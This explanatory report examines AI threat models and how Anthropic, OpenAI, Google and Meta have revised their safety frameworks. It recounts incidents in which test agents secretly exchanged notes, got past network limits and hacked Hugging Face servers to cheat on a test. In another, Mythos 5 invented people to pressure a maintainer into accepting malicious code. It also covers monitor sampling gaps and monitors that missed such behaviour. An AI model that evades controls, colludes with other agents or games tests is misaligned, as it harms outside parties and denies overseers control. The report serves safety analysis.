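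Anthropic's argument about sabotage depends on a similar assumption, that its models probably can't plan or act against the company without leaving signs. The company therefore treats the absence of signs as reassuring. thezvi points out that Anthropic didn't notice that one of its evaluations had accidentally given models access to the open internet in 141,006 runs. In three incidents, models hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

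A monitor can catch only the harmful actions it samples. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic's main monitor checks 25 per cent of potentially important actions by its common coding agents but only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. If a model took ten harmful actions, the monitor would have a 94 per cent chance of sampling at least one at the higher rate (1 − 0.75¹⁰) and a 2 per cent chance at the lower (1 − 0.998¹⁰). Even a sampled action may not reach a person, because a second filter that removes most false alarms also discards some real ones.

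A test by AISI supplied positive evidence that monitoring might have missed. In late July the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs a model acted against real targets that nobody had told it to attack. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These results were the main reason Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, although the company believed that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was reasonable because the test showed harmful behaviour that Anthropic's own tests had given little reason to expect, though it didn't show that Mythos 5 has lasting dangerous goals.

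### The steps that remain untested

Passing a capability test leaves the rest of the pathway open. The public evidence covers the five main threat models very unevenly:

| Threat model | What researchers have tested | What remains largely untested |
|---|---|---|
| Novices make a known biological weapon | Expert questions, planning on paper, separate laboratory tasks | Getting materials, joining the tasks together, avoiding detection, releasing the weapon |
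| Expert teams make a new weapon | Knowledge and design tasks on a computer | Whether AI helps such a team succeed in practice |
| Attackers break into critical systems | Finding and exploiting flaws in selected software, attacks on simulated networks, resistance to forbidden requests | Whole campaigns against defenders who respond, and the damage that follows |
| AI automates research | Tasks with known answers, diagnosis of past problems, staff estimates of speed | Whether faster research feeds on itself, and whether people could keep control of it |
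| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Behaviour in tests, and in the part of its work that monitors sample | Hidden goals, and whether sabotage would make a later model dangerous |

Evaluators can't ethically test some of these steps, such as the release of a pathogen. Others are untested because they take too long or because nobody has worked out how to study them. IFP, a US think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says much less is understood about how far such automation would accelerate AI and what the consequences would be.

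Cybersecurity is the exception, because attackers already use AI and leave evidence. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) studied people who had misused its models and tried to estimate how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. It concluded that commentators pay too much attention to AI that writes exploits, and that the greater risk is AI that helps at every stage of an attack, because it lets people with few resources work faster and against more targets. If that is right, the exploit tests that dominated the assessments of Mythos and Astra measured only part of what makes those models dangerous. However, a developer can study only the attackers it catches, and it still has to estimate what they would have achieved without AI.

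## Which changes in AI systems make a threat model out of date?

A test result describes one model with the tools and safeguards it had during the test. A threat model that relies on such results can therefore become wrong even if its authors made no mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Both organisations had relied on precautions that seemed adequate for earlier models.

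### Five kinds of change

New capabilities affect two parts of a threat model, its description of what AI systems can do and its list of obstacles to harm. The obstacles are easier to overlook. For example, if a threat model lists unreliability on long tasks as an obstacle to sabotage, an analyst who updates only the capabilities may leave that obstacle in after AI systems have become reliable.

More autonomy and better tools change the source of the harm and the steps that lead to it. In a typical misuse threat model, a person picks the target and directs the work, so the attack can move only as fast as that person. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, or are limited by human attention.

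A threat model can also become out of date when agents start sharing discoveries. Suppose a company runs 200 separate tests, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way onto the internet. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, but on average only two agents get out. If the first to succeed can leave instructions that all the others follow, the average rises to about 173. An analyst who estimated the 1 per cent correctly but assumed that the agents act independently would badly underestimate how many get out.

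Using an AI model in a new setting changes access and often the safeguards. Developers build many filters for customers, and evaluators switch them off to measure what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A risk estimate for the product could therefore be a hundred times too low for the same model in the laboratory.

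Access widens much further when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the filters, and the developer can't ban them or recall the copies. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a threat model relies on one company's filters to keep a hacking ability from criminals, it may be out of date in about half a year. New open models also change any baseline that includes freely available models.

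Attackers and defences can also change while the AI model stays the same. In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculus for every organisation. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by fromIT, a company that sells security services, the agency considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Such an analysis may list obstacles that attackers can now get past, and leave out actors who used to lack the skill. But a threat model that assumes fixed defences will overstate the danger if defenders use AI to repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

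### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that existed only to supply them with software. OpenAI had set them up to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. By late May some had got online through the same service, and an internal team noticed. A security alert followed on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

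The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response hadn't understood that agents were communicating. A day after the tests resumed, agents had found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, mostly to find answers to their test, and ran code on 41 of its servers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

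OpenAI had considered parts of this pathway. According to the technical report, the controls around the tests were meant partly to prevent unauthorised network traffic, so the engineers had anticipated that a model might reach systems it shouldn't. OpenAI's published frameworks also had categories for cyberattacks and loss of control, but the company had published no threat model in which agents on separate tasks pool their discoveries and attack another company to cheat on a test. Its *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards for a model at the High threshold only before deployment, and nobody planned to deploy this one.

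The test's difficulty was one cause, though few analysts would have listed it as a hazard. Agents that had run out of legitimate approaches kept working and tried illegitimate ones. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed in their notes.

Monitoring might have stopped the agents. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it admits that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI has since made the monitors better at spotting the behaviour seen in the incident, so they might do less well against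 unfamiliar behaviour.

Anthropic and Meta had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that both companies disclosed afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic first reported three incidents and has since found a fourth, from January 2026. It blames the models' reckless pursuit of the task and their biased reading of evidence that the surroundings were real. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults but had not expected such serious consequences. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being a simulation.

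### The AI Security Institute's test

The agents at AISI had internet access from the start, so they did not have to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they needed this access to download tools. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 invented several people and used their accounts to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

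Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Even so, testing only the other five models would have given AISI little reason to expect what Mythos 5 did.

AISI had considered the first step of this pathway, open internet access, and judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It then "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved, so its list of hazards included this step but its estimate of the risk was out of date. AISI had not anticipated the later steps, in which agents used the internet to deceive real people, and its monitoring was not designed to follow a test while it ran. The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held throughout, but it did not protect people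 outside.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it would not be enough to add a step to the threat model in which the agent mistakes real people for part of a simulation, and then remove that step with clearer instructions. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. In Anthropic's experiments on a different incident, Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, but weaker evidence made little difference. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

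Nobody died in either incident, and the damage was far below any threshold for catastrophe. The incidents matter for threat models because they involved early steps that a much worse event could share. They also exposed a gap, since most threat models describe either use by customers or a company's everyday work. Testing fits neither description, and developers and trusted outside evaluators test the newest models with some safeguards removed.

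### How much changes between reviews

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models have reached 27 hours. Over m months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of:

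2^(m / 3.6)

The next table applies this to the intervals in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

| Time between reviews | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Where the interval applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours | SB 53: summaries of risk assessments for internal use, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours | EU code: updated reports on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
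| 12 months | 10-fold | 272 hours | SB 53 and EU code: review of the whole framework |

Under a yearly review, a threat model written for agents that can do about three days' work would still be in force when they could do almost seven weeks' work. Even a quarterly review can be too slow. At this rate, the horizon goes from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, so a threat model that assumes agents can't work alone for a 40-hour week could be out of date before its next review.

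The doubling time is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and it changed by no more than 10 per cent. That would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, so a model could reach a given horizon some four months earlier or later than the chart suggests, which is longer than the three months between quarterly reviews.

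It is also unclear how much harder longer tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that flat region, multiplying task length by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, so the calculation is more reasonable for today's models than for those of a few years ago.

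A tenfold increase in agents' time horizon doesn't necessarily increase risk tenfold. A gang that lacks trustworthy recruits may gain little from an agent that can work for seven weeks, while an attack that requires 100 hours of unbroken work may go from nearly impossible to fairly easy within one interval. The calculation is most useful for deciding how often to check assumptions about what agents can't do.

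### Reviews that start when something happens

Important changes can happen between scheduled reviews, so frameworks also name events that require a new assessment. The EU's code uses both scheduled reviews and such events. Companies that sign it must model every systemic risk they identify, using state-of-the-art methods and starting from scenarios of how the harm could occur. They must update their report on a model whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Because the code counts incidents involving similar models, the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI's competitors a reason to re-examine their own.

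A company submits one of these reports when it puts a model on the market, so a research model that nobody plans to release may never have one. SB 53's quarterly summaries are useful for such models because they concern a developer's internal use of its models.

Google also ties its main assessment to release. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind, Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first deploying it externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version if new abilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Between assessments, it uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next assessment.

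The rate of progress determines how early such an alert has to come. Suppose a threat becomes serious once agents can do 200-hour tasks, the company assesses its models every six months, and new safeguards take three months to build. The alert then has to come nine months ahead. The length of task agents can do grows about 5.7-fold in that time, so the company should set the alert at 35 hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, it should set the alert at about 16 hours. Google allows for this by running its early tests more often or adjusting the alert thresholds when progress speeds up. It may also change a threshold after a model has set off the alert, if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. This is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but a company could do the same to avoid acting on an inconvenient alert, so it should publish its reasons.

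The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and mark the point at which a model may pose a significant but not yet severe risk. At these levels, Google applies safeguards in proportion to the risk and doesn't require the safety case that a critical level would. A tracked level lets analysts compare a threat model with a real system early, while a mistake would still do fairly little harm.

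So far the tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from automated AI research and misalignment. None covers hacking, the ability that caused the damage in the Hugging Face incident. Google treats hacking as a misuse risk. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only when a model is deployed outside the company, although it protects the weights in any case. If one of Google's agents attacked an outside company during an internal test, those deployment safeguards would not apply. The part of the framework on misalignment might, but only if Google had classed the test as a high-risk internal deployment.

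Changes in behaviour can give an earlier warning than changes in capability. OpenAI found in retrospect that, during a training run that contributed to its research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task and had exchanged unauthorised messages more often. Both rates rose before the agents attacked anyone, so a company that tracked them during training could have used them as leading indicators. Such indicators still depend on a monitor detecting the behaviour. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcripts of its own incidents and found that it would have missed the most worrying case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

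An indicator is also of little use unless somebody has to act on it. OpenAI had several signs between May and July, but the people who saw them treated them as faults to repair rather than as evidence against the threat model. The test in June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

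### Writing scenarios for unlisted harms

All these triggers depend on someone having thought of what to watch for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for harms that nobody has listed. The method is meant to counter the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can still work out which of its customers have property or employees in the affected area. Under the proposal, teams would write equally detailed scenarios for AI, including what causes each event and what might limit the damage. Separate groups of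 insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each event is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the second, much as analysts take scenarios out of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry. The calculation starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period t is the sum of the losses from each event:

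X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of events, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events occur at an average rate λ, and the loss from each doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected loss is λt times the average Z.

In an invented example, familiar incidents happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. A team writes a scenario for an attack that nobody has seen, and the underwriters give it a 1 per cent chance a year and a cost of $100 billion. That adds $1 billion to the expected loss, making it 11 times the figure based on experience alone. If the underwriters had put the chance at 0.1 per cent, the total would be only $200 million. The scenario covers a risk that the record leaves out, but the estimated size of that risk depends on a probability that nobody can check.

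Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate should help, because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the method to reduce excessive pessimism, since an implausible catastrophe gets a low probability once somebody has to describe it in detail. They acknowledge that the method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, which is about events nobody has thought of.

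Another problem is that each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning is practically zero, so an underwriter has to price the whole class of similar attacks. Two underwriters who define that class differently will give different answers to the same question. Insurers also measure losses in money, so the method fits a cyberattack better than a slow loss of political control.

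Analysts could estimate how many scenarios are missing from a list by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 scenarios and the other 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60. The teams have listed 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. This estimate will usually be too low, because teams that have read the same papers tend to think of the same scenarios.

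## How have developers revised their threat models, and have they lowered the bar?

A developer may rewrite its threat model to fix a gap or, less defensibly, to avoid an expensive safeguard. Since 2023 Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two, with a third promised. Many of the changes clarify a term or correct a mistaken account of how a harm could happen. A few reduced what the company had to do, above all Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

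"Lowering the bar" here means asking less of the developer. A company can do this by raising a capability threshold, since a model then has to be more dangerous before the stronger safeguards apply.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes since 2023. The table sorts the main ones into clarifications, which make a term more exact; corrections, which change the account of how a harm could happen; domains or thresholds added or dropped; and changes to the company's commitments.

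| Version | Main changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards; research threshold added; preset tests dropped | Correction; addition; changed commitment |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two | Addition; clarification |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Changed commitment (weaker) |
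| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; promise to pause dropped; sabotage added; nuclear and radiological weapons dropped | Changed commitment (mostly weaker); domains added and dropped |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold defined more exactly | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Changed commitment (stronger) |
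| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded | Correction |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress no longer crosses the research threshold; fewer employees are sure to see unredacted risk reports | Correction; changed commitment (weaker) |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic corrected one threat pathway in version 2.0 of its policy. The first version had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for those safeguards. Version 2.0 made the ability a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests.

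The same version extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and said that the delay had improved them. A longer interval may well produce better tests, but a company that extends a deadline after missing it will look as if it is excusing itself, whatever its motives.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added thresholds, but also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time the company was building models that needed the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in such neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

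The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3, the protections it already uses against people who want help with weapons. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

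Version 3.0 also removed the lower of the two research thresholds, AI R&D-4, which covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons too, and a reference to hacking as a capability under assessment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose analysis for GovAI gives their own views rather than the centre's, found no explanation for these omissions. They suggest that Anthropic may consider such harms unlikely to be catastrophic. In April, two months later, the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although its policy has no threshold for hacking.

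### The novel-weapons threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes lasted less than a year. Version 3.0 replaced it with a broader threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example instead of states. Three months later Anthropic rewrote the new threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The next table compares the version 3.0 wording with the version 3.3 wording, which version 3.4 kept.

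| Element | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 | Effect on which models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Fewer |
| Attackers | Teams with moderate resources and expert backing, for example | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Mixed: more money makes success easier, but the team may have less expertise of its own |
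| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon | Accomplish everything from design to dissemination | Fewer |
| Damage | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | More |
| Comparison | None stated | The team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only 2023's AI models | Clearer, though it adds a condition |

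Neither version of the threshold is stricter in every case. Suppose a model cuts a year from a three-year project to make a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. The model crosses the old threshold because its help is significant, but it doesn't cross the new one because it hasn't replaced the specialist. Now suppose a second model can replace the specialist, but only for weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. It crosses the new threshold but not the old one.

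There is a sound argument for the new wording. If nearly all such projects fail for lack of scarce expertise, help with the other steps adds little. The new wording also gives evaluators a benchmark, which "significantly help" does not. They could give one team a specialist and another team the model, set both a harmless task about as hard as the real one, and see whether they do equally well.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on expertise being the main barrier. If teams also fail because the work takes too long, a model that saves them a year could be very dangerous without replacing anyone. In its log, Anthropic gives no evidence on this point and doesn't name a model that would have been misjudged under the old wording. The company's August 2026 risk report has a section on the change, but the report came out after the new wording took effect.

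The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. In both versions, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, work out the most worrying pathways, and share its advice with policymakers. The much stronger security that the danger might require remains a recommendation to the industry.

### OpenAI removes persuasion and promises a rewrite

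OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and model autonomy. A model would have reached the Critical level if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. It explained, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the framework covers a specific kind of severe harm and that risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

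Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This describes the framework accurately, although OpenAI's argument was about where the risk should be handled. thezvi accepts that society itself has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track the capability.

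Another reason to keep testing for persuasion is that it could be a step in pathways OpenAI still tracks, even if it never deserved its own category. A model that could convince almost anyone could talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, or an engineer into switching off a monitor. Regulation has since led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation in the separate framework it wrote for European and Californian law. The company sets no danger levels for manipulation, though it estimates both probability and severity for the framework's other three risks. It considers manipulation easier to catch by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

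The 2025 revision also made some improvements. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the revision for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for giving prominence to misaligned models inside the company. But the post calls the framework a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the current document dates from 2023, and that models are now reaching thresholds its writers could only imagine. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect the environments in which models work. This would correct the mistake behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had left the model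 unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI changed its practice before changing the text of its framework. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company then judged Astra under the old framework and declared it Critical on 1 September. This was the right order, because rewriting the threshold first would have let OpenAI choose the result.

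The new version had not appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. When the new version appears, readers can check whether Astra would still count as Critical. The compliance framework uses almost the same words for its highest hacking tier, and OpenAI has promised to publish a justification for any material change to that framework within 30 days. It would be awkward for the company to loosen one document without changing the other or explaining why they differ.

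### Google and Meta add domains

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0, from February 2025, extended biosecurity to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and dropped autonomy as a separate domain. It also added an exploratory approach to deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

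Google added a form of persuasion five months after OpenAI had removed it. No discovery about AI in those months explains the difference. But in July the EU had published its code of practice, which requires every company that signs it to assess harmful manipulation. A new domain can therefore reflect a change in the law rather than a change in what researchers know.

By version 3.1, from April 2026, Google had merged misalignment with automated AI research. The merger makes sense for one important pathway, because a system that does a laboratory's research has the skill and access to corrupt the lab's safety work. It fits other pathways less well. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and had no part in designing their successors. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which call for some safeguards before a risk becomes severe, so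 Google's requirements became stricter in that respect.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. This is the clearest example of a developer adding a domain because AI systems had changed. A company has much more reason to worry about losing control of agents that can work alone for hours than of a chatbot that only answers questions.

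### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers make their safeguards depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI. If Anthropic had used this wider exception, it would also have made a case to the US government for regulation.

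Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them. It now promises more modest safeguards and adds stronger ones under certain conditions. The main conditions, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix, apply to models that cross its research threshold:

- If the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
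- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when the danger would be greatest. If Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of having strong, well-documented safeguards, all four would have them only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). In the other 76 per cent of cases, the second promise would not require Anthropic to delay. A third clause partly addresses these cases. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

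OpenAI still starts from its full requirements and reserves the right to relax them, as Anthropic used to. In the second version of its framework, Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

If all developers make such promises, two outcomes are stable. Either they all have strong safeguards and no one has an excuse to weaken them, or they all have weak ones and no one has to strengthen theirs first. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The outcome depends on what each company believes about the others, so public evidence about safeguards matters more than it would under unconditional promises. Anthropic similarly says that such commitments work best if developers demonstrate their safety measures in ways that others can check.

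Comparisons with rivals can also hide a risk that the companies create together. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak filters, and the models give a terrorist group a 5 per cent chance of success. If the group can switch to another model whenever one company refuses, each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would not reduce that chance, and no company accepts responsibility for it.

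Anthropic has made the argument from competition harder to use casually. Its risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total. When the risk from the industry is high and a comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company must also publish what it knows about competitors and what it has done to seek regulation. However, Anthropic still decides whether the risk is high enough for these rules to apply.

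### Four tests of a revision

Better understanding and a lowered bar can produce identical wording, so readers need other evidence to tell them apart. Four questions help.

A company's reason for a change is more credible if the company gave it before a model reached the threshold, because it didn't yet know which of its products would benefit from the change. A reason given later may still be true, since people often study a threshold properly only when a model gets close to it, but it needs better evidence.

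Applying the old and new wording to the same models shows whether the old wording would have required more. A correction will often add some cases and remove others, as the new weapons threshold does. Such a change could still lower the bar if the company added cases that no model will meet for years and removed ones its next model would meet.

*Is the evidence public?* An argument that outsiders can follow is better than a bare assertion, and test results they can examine are better still.

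Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires outsiders to review changes to its threat models. Anthropic's board must approve changes, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under OpenAI's compliance framework, material changes go to a safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Readers' comments after publication led Anthropic to clarify its research threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, but such comments would be even more useful before a change takes effect.

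The table applies the first three questions to the most disputed changes.

| Change | Reason given in time? | Old wording required more? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders (2.2) | Only just | Yes | An argument, without data |
| Anthropic drops its lower research threshold (3.0) | Doubtful | Yes | Partial |
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause (3.0) | Yes | Yes, unless the exception for rivals applied | A detailed argument |
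| Anthropic rewords the novel-weapons threshold (3.3) | Unclear | In some cases; in others it required less | Little in the log |
| OpenAI removes persuasion (2025) | Yes | Yes | Criteria, but little evidence that persuasion fails them |

The change on insiders took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the threat required many people to have an unguarded model, that a way to evade the filters was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument has a gap, because a single employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may have been right that this was improbable, but it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it and published no estimate that would let others judge the probability.

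The strongest example of a lowered bar is Anthropic's removal of its lower research threshold, which was automating a junior researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, the company was still struggling to rule out that this threshold had been reached. Two weeks later it had removed the threshold, along with the requirement to explain, for any model that crossed it, how the company had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is much harder to reach.

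In its place, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and each report must cover sabotage by misaligned models. This gives outsiders more information. But the standard is looser, because Anthropic now has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, and a company could say yes even if it considered those risks unacceptably high by its old standard.

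OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework while its published ratings still put its models at "medium", a level that allowed release, so it didn't need the change to release them. But the first framework would have required it to keep measuring persuasion in each new frontier model, and nobody can tell from the current one whether a later model would have reached "high". The change narrowed what OpenAI promises to look for. Whether it was justified depends on how much harm persuasion could do, and OpenAI's criteria alone can't settle that.

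### Was the promise to pause worth keeping?

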